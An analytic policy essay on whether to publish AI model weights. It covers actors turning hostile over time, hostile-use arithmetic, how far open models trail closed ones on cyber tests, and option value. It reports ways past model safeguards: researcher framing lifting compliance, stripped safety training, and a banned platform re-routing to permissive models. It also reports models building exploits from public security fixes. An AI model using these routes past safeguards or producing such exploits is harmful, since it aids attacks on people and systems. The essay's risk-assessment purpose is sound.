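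A model would probably have added little to what Ivins could do in his own field. It could add more for the much larger number of people who have laboratory skills but know nothing about weapons. The main safeguard may be that these people don't want to do harm, and a few of them may come to want it for reasons no assessor could predict, such as a grievance at work or an illness.

### Criminals who take a side

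Conti was a Russian-speaking ransomware gang that broke into organisations' computers, locked their files and demanded payment. On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the gang announced its full support for the Russian government and threatened to retaliate against the critical infrastructure of anyone who attacked Russia. It later softened the statement, saying it was not allied with any government. Within days of the announcement, someone leaked a large archive of the gang's internal messages.

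Conti had the same members and tools after the announcement as in the week before. It was already hostile in that it extorted money, but now it threatened sabotage on behalf of a state. This change took about a day, compared with several years for Aum's. The threat is weak evidence of what the gang would have done, and its retreat suggests that its members disagreed or feared the consequences.

The episode complicates estimates that treat small actors as independent of one another. If a war can lead criminal gangs to support one side at the same time as it draws in governments, many actors may turn hostile in the same month.

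### How fast people turn

Danzig and colleagues report that Tomomasa Nakagawa joined Aum in February 1988 and qualified as a doctor that spring. He took vows as a monk on 31 August 1989. On 4 November, 21 months after joining, he helped to kill the lawyer's family. Afterwards he was nervous and depressed, and Asahara had him locked in a tiny cell for a month with recorded sermons playing day and night. When asked whether the later violence had troubled him, he said it had not.

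The Atlantic Council argues in a commentary that the time between recruitment and action has shortened over the past 25 years, largely because of social media and other modern technology. The claim is plausible, but the change is hard to measure. The main American source for measuring it is PIRUS, a dataset of individual extremists that the START consortium at the University of Maryland compiles from public records such as court papers and news reports. Researchers can use it to compare how long people took to go from first contact with extremist ideas to a crime.

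PIRUS covers people whose extremism became visible, for example through an arrest or a violent death. People who held the same ideas for years and did nothing mostly don't appear, so the dataset cannot show what share of people with extremist views go on to act. It is also biased towards fast cases among recent recruits, because someone who first met extremist ideas in 2024 and will take five years to act cannot be in the records yet. Comparing recruits of 2010 with recruits of 2024 would therefore show a drop in the average time from first contact to action even if nothing had changed. Comparing people by the year of their crime avoids this error, but it still relies on a guess about when the process began.

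Whether radicalisation takes 6 months or 30, someone with no extremist views on the day a model's weights are released has time to become violent while the model is still useful.

### What a stated purpose tells a model

Developers of guarded models try to deal with intent one request at a time, by training a model to refuse people who seem to want harm. Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit, tested how well this works in a pilot published in July 2026. Adam Hadley, its director, described the design in CTC Sentinel (2026). His team graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed. The requests covered 26 of about 150 ways that terrorists might misuse AI. Each test was a single question and answer, and the testers did not rephrase refused questions.

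The testers put each request in three forms. The user openly wanted to cause harm in one, gave no harmful purpose in another, and claimed to be a researcher in the third. Models complied with 17 per cent of requests when the stated reason was harm and 42 per cent when it was research, although the technical content was the same.

Other people had already removed the safety training from two of the 27 models, and these complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests. If the overall figures include both models, and if both complied at those rates whatever the user said, the other 25 complied with about 11 per cent of openly harmful requests and about 38 per cent of requests from supposed researchers, somewhat less than the overall figures.

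Stated intent is a weak filter even when a model's safeguards are intact, because a user whose aims have changed has no reason to say so. Someone who asked honest research questions in 2025 and became violent in 2026 could make the same requests in both years.

A closed developer has other evidence, such as a customer's previous requests and payment details. A pilot with one question per conversation could not measure how much that helps, and it did not find that closed models as a class refused more reliably. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) ranks Anthropic's closed Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, as the safest, with the Chinese model MiniMax close behind. The two versions stripped of their safeguards and two models from Mistral came last. But users can also remove Falcon3's safeguards, because its weights are open.

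The testers judged that about a third of all responses gave real help beyond a web search. They had software run equivalent searches, collected what a competent person would find in a similar time, and graded the difference. Their organisation campaigns on the subject, and they assessed only the text of the answers. Nobody checked whether a person could have done anything with them. The tests were in English only, and Hadley regards the results as a lower bound because a real user would keep asking.

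### Counting plots that involved AI

Tech Against Terrorism also keeps an incident tracker, which by July 2026 listed over 30 publicly known cases of people using AI for practical help with terrorist, extremist or mass violence. The cases involved at least 11 AI tools, and the group links them to more than 70 deaths. Its announcement does not explain which cases qualify, how the group verified them, or how much the AI contributed to each. AI may not have helped to cause every one of those deaths, even if the attacker consulted a chatbot.

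Small Wars Journal (2025) reported that notably more attackers and plotters used freely available AI products for planning and research during 2025. Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian militant group, and found that they had used AI to plan attacks. Islamic State members had trained some of the militants in person. However, analysts who track American terrorism warn in Lawfare that people can mistake a few cases for a large trend, and that rules for counting cases are hard to apply consistently.

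The Boko Haram members used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, according to the Deutsche Welle report *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026). All four are commercial services, so those cases are better evidence that violent groups want help from AI than that open weights have given them extra help. The public record may also overrepresent closed services, because investigators can obtain chat logs from a company, but someone who runs a model privately leaves no logs with a provider. Hadley adds that arrests come months or years after the behaviour they reveal.

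### Why few such turns have led to mass deaths

Almost nobody who turns violent tries to use a weapon of mass destruction, and those who try usually fail. When Bleek wrote about Aum, he counted only two known efforts by non-state actors to make and spread anthrax or other airborne biological weapons: Aum's programme and the 2001 anthrax letters. Two cases are too few to show whether the rate is rising, but they show that regulators shouldn't treat every angry person with a biology degree as a likely attacker.

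Bergen lists many smaller failures. Al-Qaeda in Iraq set off chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007, but the blasts rather than the chlorine killed the victims. Islamic State once governed more people than live in New York City and recruited 40,000 foreign fighters, yet it produced only weak mustard gas. Attackers with no scientific training have often killed more people by ordinary means. The gunman at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando killed 49 people in 2016, about ten times as many as the anthrax letters did.

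Aum's biological weapons program failed despite millions of dollars, trained staff and repeated attempts. Its toxin and anthrax apparently harmed nobody, and some members who accidentally exposed themselves did not fall ill. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, saw this as a sign that large-scale bioterrorism is considerably harder than people had feared. Danzig gave part of the reason in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), writing, "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab". Endo had trained in viruses and lacked that feel. The old remark that people able to cause a catastrophe are unwilling and those willing are unable fits Aum's biological work fairly well, but not its use of sarin.

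Sceptics say much the same about AI. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin argue in CTC Sentinel's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* that generative AI makes terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do, and that many of the feared uses remain hypothetical. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that the effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Rueben Dass, a researcher in Singapore, told Deutsche Welle that he expects more attacks to involve AI but doubts that it will make them more successful. Emily Klein of Moonshot, a company that counters online extremism and is unrelated to the Chinese AI developer of that name, sees no clear evidence that AI is creating more terrorists. AI may still push people further towards terrorism by agreeing with grievances they already hold.

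Hadley accepts most of the sceptics' reasoning but draws the opposite conclusion from one part of it. He argues that if terrorists prefer tools that are cheap, simple and easy to adapt, a capable open-weight model without its safeguards suits them well and lets them work unobserved. This description fits small models better than the largest ones, which need expensive hardware, but he replies that somebody in a permissive country could host a large model and sell access to it. He would still allow open releases in general, but asks developers to test, before publishing a model, whether others can remove its safeguards, and to limit or withhold the release if they can and the model is highly capable.

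Danzig and colleagues warn against taking comfort from Aum's mistakes, because the group persisted with sarin through accidents and setbacks until it could kill. Bergen, who thinks officials exaggerated the danger from such weapons after 2001, now believes that AI and synthetic biology could lower the barriers to making them. Whether published weights would do so depends on whether a model can replace the practical experience that Endo lacked. A regulator could test this by giving the model to volunteers with training similar to Endo's and plenty of money, and measuring how far they get with a harmless organism.

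## How long permanence matters: a worked calculation and the evidence on obsolescence

A published model adds to the danger only during its uplift window, however often states and groups turn hostile. Few people or governments have time to change their aims if the window closes within months, but if it stays open for ten years, some governments will fall and wars may start while the model is still useful.

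### Forty peaceful actors

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the length of the window. Suppose 40 actors have the skill and equipment to do serious harm with a model. All of them are peaceful on the day its developer publishes the weights, and each has a 1 per cent chance per year of turning hostile, independently of the others. With N actors, a yearly chance h and a window of W years, the formula used earlier for independent chances becomes

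P(at least one turns hostile in the window) = 1 − (1 − h)^(N × W)

The formula ignores how long a hostile actor has the model's help. A state that turns hostile in the last week of the window can do less with the model than one that turns in the first. A fuller measure is the hostile actor-year, meaning one hostile actor with the model's help for one year. About N × h × W actors turn hostile during the window, and on average they turn halfway through it, with W ÷ 2 years left. After an open release, the expected total is therefore

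N × h × W² ÷ 2

Doubling the window quadruples this total, because twice as many actors turn hostile and each has twice as long to use the model.

Now suppose that the developer keeps the model closed, serves all 40 actors, and cuts off any that turn hostile after a detection delay of d years. Most hostile actors get d years of help, and those that turn near the end of the window get less. The expected total is

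N × h × (W × d − d² ÷ 2)

The table compares the two totals for a detection delay of three months.

| Uplift window | Chance that at least one actor turns hostile | Hostile actor-years, open release | Hostile actor-years, closed access | Open ÷ closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 12.5% | 0.022 | 0.021 | 1.07 |
| 2 years | 55% | 0.80 | 0.19 | 4.3 |
| 10 years | 98% | 20 | 0.99 | 20 |

The ten-year figure for open release is slightly too high because the formula allows an actor that has already turned hostile to do so again. The exact figure is a little over 19.

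Publishing the weights adds about half a day of hostile use in expectation with a four-month window, about seven months with a two-year window, and 19 years with a ten-year window. Permanence adds little hostile use when the window is about as short as the detection delay, because the developer would have cut off almost no one before the model stopped mattering.

N and h cancel out of the ratio in the last column, so a regulator who knows the window and the delay can work out how many times more hostile use an open release allows without knowing how often capable actors turn hostile. She still needs h to judge whether the total is large enough to worry about. If h were 0.1 per cent, the ten-year total would be 2 instead of 20, but the ratio would still be 20.

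The example leaves out actors that are already hostile on the release date. Over four months, one such actor adds a third of a hostile actor-year, 15 times as much as all 40 initially peaceful actors together. Over ten years it adds 10 hostile actor-years, half as much as those 40. An assessor who counts only current enemies therefore underestimates the total slightly for a model that will soon be obsolete and badly for one that stays useful for a decade.

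Closed access helps less if the developer misses some hostile customers. Suppose it catches half of them after three months and never catches the other half, who use front companies. The ratio for a two-year window then falls from 4.3 to 1.6, and it can't rise above 2 however long the window is. A government that wants to keep models closed because customers' aims may change also needs developers that can detect those changes.

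### Shorter hostility and sudden wars

Some hostile actors lose interest or make peace. If hostility lasts two years on average, as it might for a violent group, the ten-year total for an open release falls from 20 hostile actor-years to about 6.4, and the ratio falls from 20 to about 7. The four-month figures barely change. Temporary hostility therefore makes permanence matter less mainly when the window is long.

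Hostile actor-years are a good measure for harms that build up with use, such as repeated extortion, but a poor one for harms that take a single act. An actor that is hostile for only a month may release a virus in that month, so the chance that anyone turns hostile matters more for that kind of harm.

The example also assumes that actors turn hostile independently, but one war can turn many of them at once. Suppose instead that each year there is a 4 per cent chance of a war that turns 10 of the 40 hostile. The expected number of actors that turn hostile over two years is still 0.8. However, the chance that any do falls from 55 per cent to 8 per cent, and the chance that ten or more do rises from less than one in 100 million to 8 per cent. If defenders could cope with one new attacker but not with ten, the war scenario would be far more dangerous.

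Wars also make closed access more valuable, because it is obvious when one has started. If the developer cut off the hostile states within a week instead of three months, the ratio for a two-year window would rise from 4.3 to about 52. That assumes the aggressor had not benefited from the model before the war. A state that planned the war could use the model to finish its preparations, and losing access on the day of the attack would then do it little harm.

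### How far open models trail closed ones

The strongest evidence that the window is short comes from the lag, the time open-weight models take to match the leading closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into a single score for each model. In May 2026 it estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. In October 2025 it had estimated a lag of three months, or about 7 points.

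Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, just below the 153.5 of Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, which had come out five months earlier. Scores for single models are uncertain. Epoch AI's range for Kimi K2.6 is 148 to 159, which is wider than the average gap between open and closed models.

Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a similar figure, which Mozilla obtained by a different method. Mozilla used data from METR, a research non-profit that measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Open models trailed closed ones by about 4.4 months on this measure. Task length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months.

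Mozilla advocates for open models, and its chief technology officer described the report as partly advocacy. More recent news also casts doubt on a quick catch-up. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the lag of Chinese models, most of them open-weight, could grow to about nine months. American regulators have made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in other Asian countries, and American developers have made it harder to train new models on their models' outputs.

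Public benchmarks may also make open models look better than they are. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers cannot see, and found that the public ones understate open models' lag by almost a factor of two, so a measured lag of four months might be seven or eight. But the post also notes that testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may serve them at lower quality and make the lag look larger than it is.

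Skill at hacking matters more than general ability for an attack on computer systems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this skill directly in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. It tested models on 70 tasks, ranging from ones that suit a novice with some technical background to ones that need ten years' experience. Zhipu AI's open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February.

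AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, from November 2025. The two tests gave a lag of 4 to 7 months, shorter than the 6 to 10 months AISI had measured through most of 2025. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it had fewer such networks than individual tasks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of the same February model, and its overall ability similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

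### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

The two institutes then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together, before Moonshot published its weights. CAISI (2026) released the results on 23 July and updated them on 12 August. One test, ExploitBench, has 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. Kimi K3 never managed to run an attacker's own code on the target, the most serious result, while the most capable closed models did so in 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

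In the simulated company network, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, Kimi K3 step 17 and the leading American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models finished it in six and seven. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if somebody directed it to and gave it a way in. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the model would probably do worse against a well-run company. The testers called the results preliminary because Moonshot's hosting of the model limited them to a few tests.

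These results came out before Zhipu AI released GLM-5.3 in August. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found in October that GLM-5.3 matched the leading closed models of six to seven months earlier on a cybersecurity-only version of Epoch AI's score. Kumari's *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026) reported a more alarming comparison from Anthropic's own tests. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, and Anthropic's closed Mythos Preview did so in 56. Mythos Preview dates from April, so on that test alone the open model trailed by about four months.

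Anthropic competes with Zhipu AI and has argued for controls on dangerous models, so independent testers should repeat the comparison. The results still show how quickly the gap between open and closed models can change. In July, AISI warned that its lag figures did not predict whether open models would match the large jump that closed models made in April, and within weeks an open model had apparently matched part of it.

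### Why the lag is not the window

The lag is how long after a closed model an equally good open one is likely to appear. The uplift window is how long a particular release helps a particular hostile actor. The two are about equal in one case, when the developer of the leading closed model publishes its weights. Other companies' open models would have reached the same level four to seven months later, so the release makes that level openly available about that much sooner.

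For a company whose model is already behind the closed leaders, the window may be much shorter. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 came out within a few weeks of each other, and GLM-5.3 appears to be better at hacking. If Moonshot had kept its weights private, a hostile state that wanted help with hacking would have had to wait perhaps a month or two for GLM-5.3.

If the decision is a rule for all developers, such as a treaty, the window can be far longer than the lag. If no one released open models of a given ability, hostile actors would have to build their own, steal one or do without. A release under such a rule would help them until defences caught up, which could take years. A lag of four months cannot be used to estimate that period, because the lag depends on the releases that the rule would prevent.

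The lag also varies with the kind of harm. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a measured lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs. AISI warns that its cyber results support no conclusions about other abilities. The hacking figures therefore can't show how much sooner a release would make help with pathogens available, and that is where a mistake would do the most harm.

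Actors also differ in how soon they can use a released model. Kimi K3's files take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's listed setup for running it needs at least 64 specialised processors, according to Tom's Hardware. Mozilla calls the model open but says most people who have it can't run it. The best open model that fits on a single server scores 10 points below the top one on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and the best that fits on a single processor scores 23 points below. A state with a data centre could use Kimi K3 on the day of release, but a violent group with a few thousand dollars would have to wait for a smaller model of the same quality. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the leading ones within a year.

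A growing lag would give defenders longer to prepare, but the best model already published would also stay useful to attackers for longer, as it would if governments blocked stronger ones.

### Two releases that each look harmless

A new open model often makes the last one redundant, so the objection that every release is soon superseded has some force. But the objection becomes misleading when several developers use it at once.

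Suppose two companies plan to publish equally capable models four months apart. The first says its release adds only four months of risk, because its rival's model will be out by then. The second says its release adds no risk, because an equally capable model is already available. Both statements are true, but together they account for only four months of risk, even though hostile actors have the models' capabilities permanently.

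With the 40 actors in the earlier example, the first company would report 0.022 hostile actor-years and the second would report zero. If defences took ten years to make the ability harmless, the real total would be about 20, some 900 times the first company's figure. A regulator who governs only the first company can't do much about this, because refusing its release would delay access to the ability by only four months. A regulator who governs both, or governments acting together, should assess the two releases as one.

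Zhipu AI and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, address part of the problem in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). The framework recommends that developers periodically review whether the combined trend in ability has changed the level at which they should stop publishing. It also sets fixed "red lines" for harms such as biological attacks, under which developers should not release a model that crosses one, even if rivals' models are as capable. Because these limits don't depend on which models were published recently, a series of small increases in ability can't get around them.

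Other parts of the framework are less robust. Tse and colleagues would scrutinize open models most heavily if they surpass the leading closed models, and would give those well below the leaders lighter treatment, such as simplified evaluation. As the leaders improve, a model of the same ability would move from heavy to light scrutiny without becoming less dangerous. Kimi K3 was well below the leading closed models in July 2026 but could still sometimes carry out a complete attack on a small company's network.

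On the simulated network, two more gains as large as Kimi K3's over GLM-5.2 would take an open model to step 29, slightly beyond the average of the leading closed models in July. Each gain would look moderate compared with only the previous model, but together they would take open models from a third of the way through the attack to nearly the end.

### Falling costs and a growing number of capable actors

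The example held the number of capable actors at 40, but that number should rise as models get cheaper to run. AISI found that a full attempt at its simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, another open-weight model. On the individual tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost 28 cents. These figures are based on advertised prices, and V4-Pro did worse than the others in the network. Still, the price of a moderately capable attempt fell a long way in a few months.

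Low prices make an unreliable model more dangerous because attackers can afford to run it many times. Kimi K3 finished the simulated attack in one of ten attempts. If each attempt had a 10 per cent chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Repeated attempts against a real company would probably alert its staff, but a criminal with many possible victims can try each of them once.

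Suppose falling costs steadily raise the number of actors able to use a model from 40 to 120 over ten years. With the same 1 per cent yearly chance of turning hostile, and nobody hostile at the start, the ten-year total for an open release rises from 20 hostile actor-years to about 47. The later years add the most because there are more capable actors and more of them have had time to turn hostile.

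A hostile expert can also raise the number directly. Tse and colleagues point out that a skilled team can strip out a model's safeguards once and publish the result, so ordinary users need not do it themselves. A single state or criminal group that turned hostile could therefore help many people who already wanted to do harm but lacked the skill.

### How fast defences adapt

Defences can end the period in which a released model is useful to attackers, even if nobody releases a better model. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. They can use the strongest closed systems to find and repair weaknesses before the same abilities become available without safeguards. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls this kind of interval an "adaptation buffer". A six-month lag is long enough to put some defences in place but far too short for others.

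Web browsers are a good test because their makers can update them quickly. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, the change appears in public code before most users receive the update. An attacker can work out the flaw from the fix and attack people who still have the old version. Anthropic says that users used to be protected during this interval because few people could do this analysis, and that leading models have largely removed that protection.

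Anthropic tested this with Mythos Preview, whose weights it has not published. The model built eight working attacks from 18 recent Firefox fixes without human help. It also worked on fixes for Windows, whose source code is not public. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that the model produced its first demonstration against Windows within 31 minutes, and that the slowest of its eight complete attacks took about 5.7 hours.

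An open-weight model could do something similar a few months later. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 the information that was public when each new version of Firefox came out, and told it to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer. The model succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. Preparing the experiment cost over $100,000, so a first-time attacker would pay much more than $1,000.

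The same researchers spent about $100,000 trying to attack Google Chrome and failed, which suggests that better defences still matter. They caution that a stronger model or better instructions might have succeeded.

The attacks on the most recent versions had also relied on an unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it, and Mozilla quickly fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October. Two days later, according to Thomas, in *Firefox*, Mozilla explained how it would spread out certain fixes so that an attacker who learns of one flaw has fewer clues to the next. Firefox and Chrome now ship weekly updates. Ament and colleagues think even these may be too slow, since they built their attacks in under two days.

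These experiments show that an old model's knowledge of particular flaws loses value as users install the fixes, but its skill at turning a fix into an attack applies to every fix published later. A copy of GLM-5.3 could therefore still be useful to an attacker in 2030 if updates took a week to reach users. The model stops being useful for this when companies deliver updates faster than it can turn them into attacks, whether or not a better model appears.

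Many organisations can't do that. Axios notes that most attacks use known flaws that companies have not yet fixed, partly because staff have to test updates and shut systems down to install them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes a disagreement over how much this matters. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that an open model which stops one attack can help stop millions more. Papadatos, who opposes publishing dangerous abilities, answers that hospitals cannot adapt within a week, as ransomware gangs do. Each may be right about different organisations, since few hospitals have technical staff like Hugging Face's.

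The example with the 40 actors can also include the effect of defences. Suppose that a dangerous ability appears in a closed model, defenders start work the same day, and an open model with the same ability follows six months later. If defenders finish within six months, there is no period of exposure. If they need two years, the exposure lasts 18 months and the expected total is 0.45 hostile actor-years. If they need five years, the total is about 4. Lengthening the lag from six months to nine would cut the two-year total by 31 per cent and the five-year total by only 11 per cent. Slowing open models down therefore reduces the total by a larger proportion where defenders are already fairly quick.

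Vaccines and treatments are likely to be among the slowest defences, as Amodei fears. For a model that gives real help with an engineered pathogen, a lag of a few months would hardly matter, and ten years is a more realistic window than four months.

Few actors would want to start a pandemic, which could offset the longer window in the pathogen case. If one hostile actor in 1,000 would release a virus, as supposed earlier for states, the ten-year total would be 0.02 hostile actor-years, about the same as the four-month total for ordinary hostility. The expected loss would still be much greater, because a pathogen attack could do far more damage than a hacking attack.

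Some biological defences could be quicker to put in place than vaccines. Tse and colleagues list a requirement that companies making DNA to order check what customers request and refuse sequences from dangerous organisms. Governments could impose this on a limited number of suppliers without waiting for a medical discovery. It would shorten the window for a group that has to order its DNA, but not for a state with the machines to make its own.

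## Whether waiting is worth its cost

A developer that keeps a model closed can still release its weights later, but until then defenders, researchers and businesses go without them. A regulator who worries that capable actors may turn hostile has to weigh the value of keeping that option against the benefits lost by waiting. Economists have studied this kind of comparison since the 1970s.

### Where the idea of option value comes from

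If a government lets somebody build on an unspoilt valley, nobody can restore it, and people may later discover that they valued it more than they thought. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that a planner who expects to learn more should count an extra benefit of leaving the valley alone for now. The benefit comes from being able to act on what she learns, so it exists even if she isn't averse to risk. They concluded that efficient policy in such cases will generally restrict the activity to some extent. That year, Claude Henry named this the irreversibility effect.

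According to the OECD, the argument for waiting depends on uncertainty, an irreversible step and an opportunity to learn. A weight release plainly involves the first two, but it is much less clear whether a regulator can learn anything useful about adversaries' future intent by waiting.

Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, applied similar reasoning to business, arguing that a firm should commit to an irreversible project only when the cost of deferring it exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting. His 1983 article of the same name introduced the "bad news principle", that only the possible bad outcomes affect the choice between investing now and waiting. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, points out that Bernanke's option value differs from Arrow, Fisher and Henry's. Under both, however, keeping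 the chance to say no has value.

### A release-or-wait example

Suppose that publishing a model's weights brings a benefit of 10 in the first year, in whatever unit the regulator uses. Later it brings either a further benefit of 50, with probability 0.8, or a loss of 100, with probability 0.2. If the regulator waits a year, she learns which it will be and can refuse the release if it is the loss.

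| | Release now | Wait, then release only on good news | Wait, learn nothing, then release |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Later, good outcome (80%) | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Later, bad outcome (20%) | −100 | 0 | −100 |
| Expected value | 30 | 40 | 20 |

Waiting gives up the 10 that the model would have earned in the first year but avoids an expected loss of 0.2 × 100 = 20, for a net gain of 10. If she learns nothing during the year, she gives up the 10 without reducing the expected loss.

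Now raise the good outcome from 50 to 80. Releasing now is worth 54 and waiting is worth 64, so waiting still leads by 10. The good outcome doesn't affect the choice because she gets it either way. She should wait whenever

probability of the bad outcome × loss > first-year benefit

*More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"* similarly finds that a firm's threshold for investing can stay the same when only its highest possible profits change. A promise of great benefits in the distant future is therefore a weak argument against delaying an AI model's release by a year. Supporters of immediate release have to show that the year itself matters.

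Models often provide most of their benefits early because rivals soon overtake them. If a model provided benefits of 40 in the first year and 20 later, instead of 10 and 50, releasing it now would be worth 36 and waiting only 16. But a closed model can still provide benefits through the developer's service. With the original figures of 10 and 50, if the service's customers got 7 of the first year's 10, waiting would be worth 47 and releasing now 30.

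The example also assumes that the news is always right. If the year reveals only half of the bad cases, waiting is worth 30, the same as releasing now. A regulator who wrongly refuses a safe model also loses the later 50. If she catches every bad case but refuses a quarter of the good ones, waiting is again worth 30. If the good outcome were worth 80 instead of 50, refusing about 16 per cent of the good ones would be enough to make waiting no better than releasing now. News about people's intentions is rarely reliable, and the bad news principle holds only when the news is.

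### Waiting for news about intent

The example assumes that one year is enough to resolve the uncertainty about intent. In practice, news about intent keeps arriving without resolving it, since a peaceful 2027 doesn't rule out a coup in 2028. A regulator who waits a year to learn more can give the same reason for waiting every year. The table's value of 40 for waiting assumes that the regulator releases the model four times out of five. If she never releases it, waiting is worth nothing, and she would have done better to release it on the first day.

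Whether it makes sense to wait indefinitely depends on what a developer learns while waiting. Suppose a released model earns 10 every year until a capable actor turns hostile, which causes a net loss of 100 and ends the calculation. Suppose also that she knows the yearly chance of this and that it never changes. At 5 per cent, the expected loss is 5 a year, less than the 10 the model earns, so she should release now. At 20 per cent, the expected loss is 20, so she should refuse this year and every later year for the same reason.

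The case for never releasing does not depend on option value. At 20 per cent, the release would lose more than it gained in an average year, so she should refuse it even if she could never revisit that refusal. She learns nothing from peaceful years because she already knew the odds.

She does learn from peaceful years if she is unsure of the odds of war. Say she thinks a yearly chance of 2 per cent and one of 30 per cent are equally likely. The average is 16 per cent, so she waits. Each peaceful year makes the higher figure less plausible, and after three of them her average is about 9.5 per cent. The expected loss is now below 10, so she can release. She would wait longer if she suspected that some states behave well until the day a war begins.

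Since people can always find another reason to extend a hold, its terms should state in advance what would end it. A numerical threshold is one option, but it relies on a probability that nobody can measure directly. Events are easier to check. The hold might end when the law requires DNA suppliers to screen their orders, or when another company publishes an equally capable model, because the hold would then no longer keep those capabilities out of anyone's reach. The simplest rule is a fixed term, with the hold lapsing after, say, two years unless the regulator publishes new evidence for renewing it.

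Tse and colleagues provide part of such a rule. Their framework sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers release green models fully, restrict or stage the release of yellow ones, and suspend the release of red ones until they have re-evaluated them. The limits depend partly on how well society can withstand an attack, so a model could leave the red zone as defences improve, without anyone having to judge a foreign government's aims. The framework sets no deadline for the re-evaluation, so a developer could withhold a model indefinitely.

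Özcan and colleagues would open advanced models only when credible evidence shows that developers can manage the risks. They say the absence of catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety, which is a fair warning against complacency. But a regulator who delayed a release for fear of future hostility could never end the delay if she gave no weight to years without such misuse.

### When better information favours release

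The economist Larry Epstein showed in 1980 that expecting better information later can justify either more or less of an irreversible action now, depending on how the payoffs respond to that action. Hanemann adds that some conclusions about option value need modifying when the choice is a matter of degree rather than all or nothing. Model releases are a matter of degree, since a developer can publish a smaller model or withhold the most dangerous abilities.

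Information can favour release if it is useful after publication as well as before. In the example, the regulator could use bad news only to refuse release. Suppose a warning also lets a government stockpile treatments in time, cutting the loss from 100 to 40. Releasing now is then worth 10 + 40 − 8 = 42, slightly more than the 40 from waiting. A regulator who expects good warnings and can respond to them has less reason to hold a model back.

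Releasing a model can also produce this information. Tse and colleagues suggest that outside users of open models can find threats the developer missed, which might allow developers to raise their limits over time. But these findings come too late for the model already released, and they are more about what models can do than what states will want.

### What Anthropic learned from a closed model

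The best evidence of what a developer can learn while access stays closed is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). It describes many operations, including five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons.

The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity better. Such research can help vaccine designers, and the applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists disguised access to Claude from countries Anthropic doesn't serve.

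Anthropic banned the accounts, but the platform's operator was back within days. The operator then changed the software to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. A calculation that assumes a developer can permanently cut off a hostile customer therefore overstates the benefit of closed access, at least for determined customers.

In the second case, a researcher planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The classifiers confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged the models' help to be mostly clerical. In the third, a customer of a reseller got Claude Opus 5 to draft a whole grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. The classifiers let it through because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. The last two cases involved toxins, and in one the researcher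 told Claude to keep descriptions vague in official progress reports.

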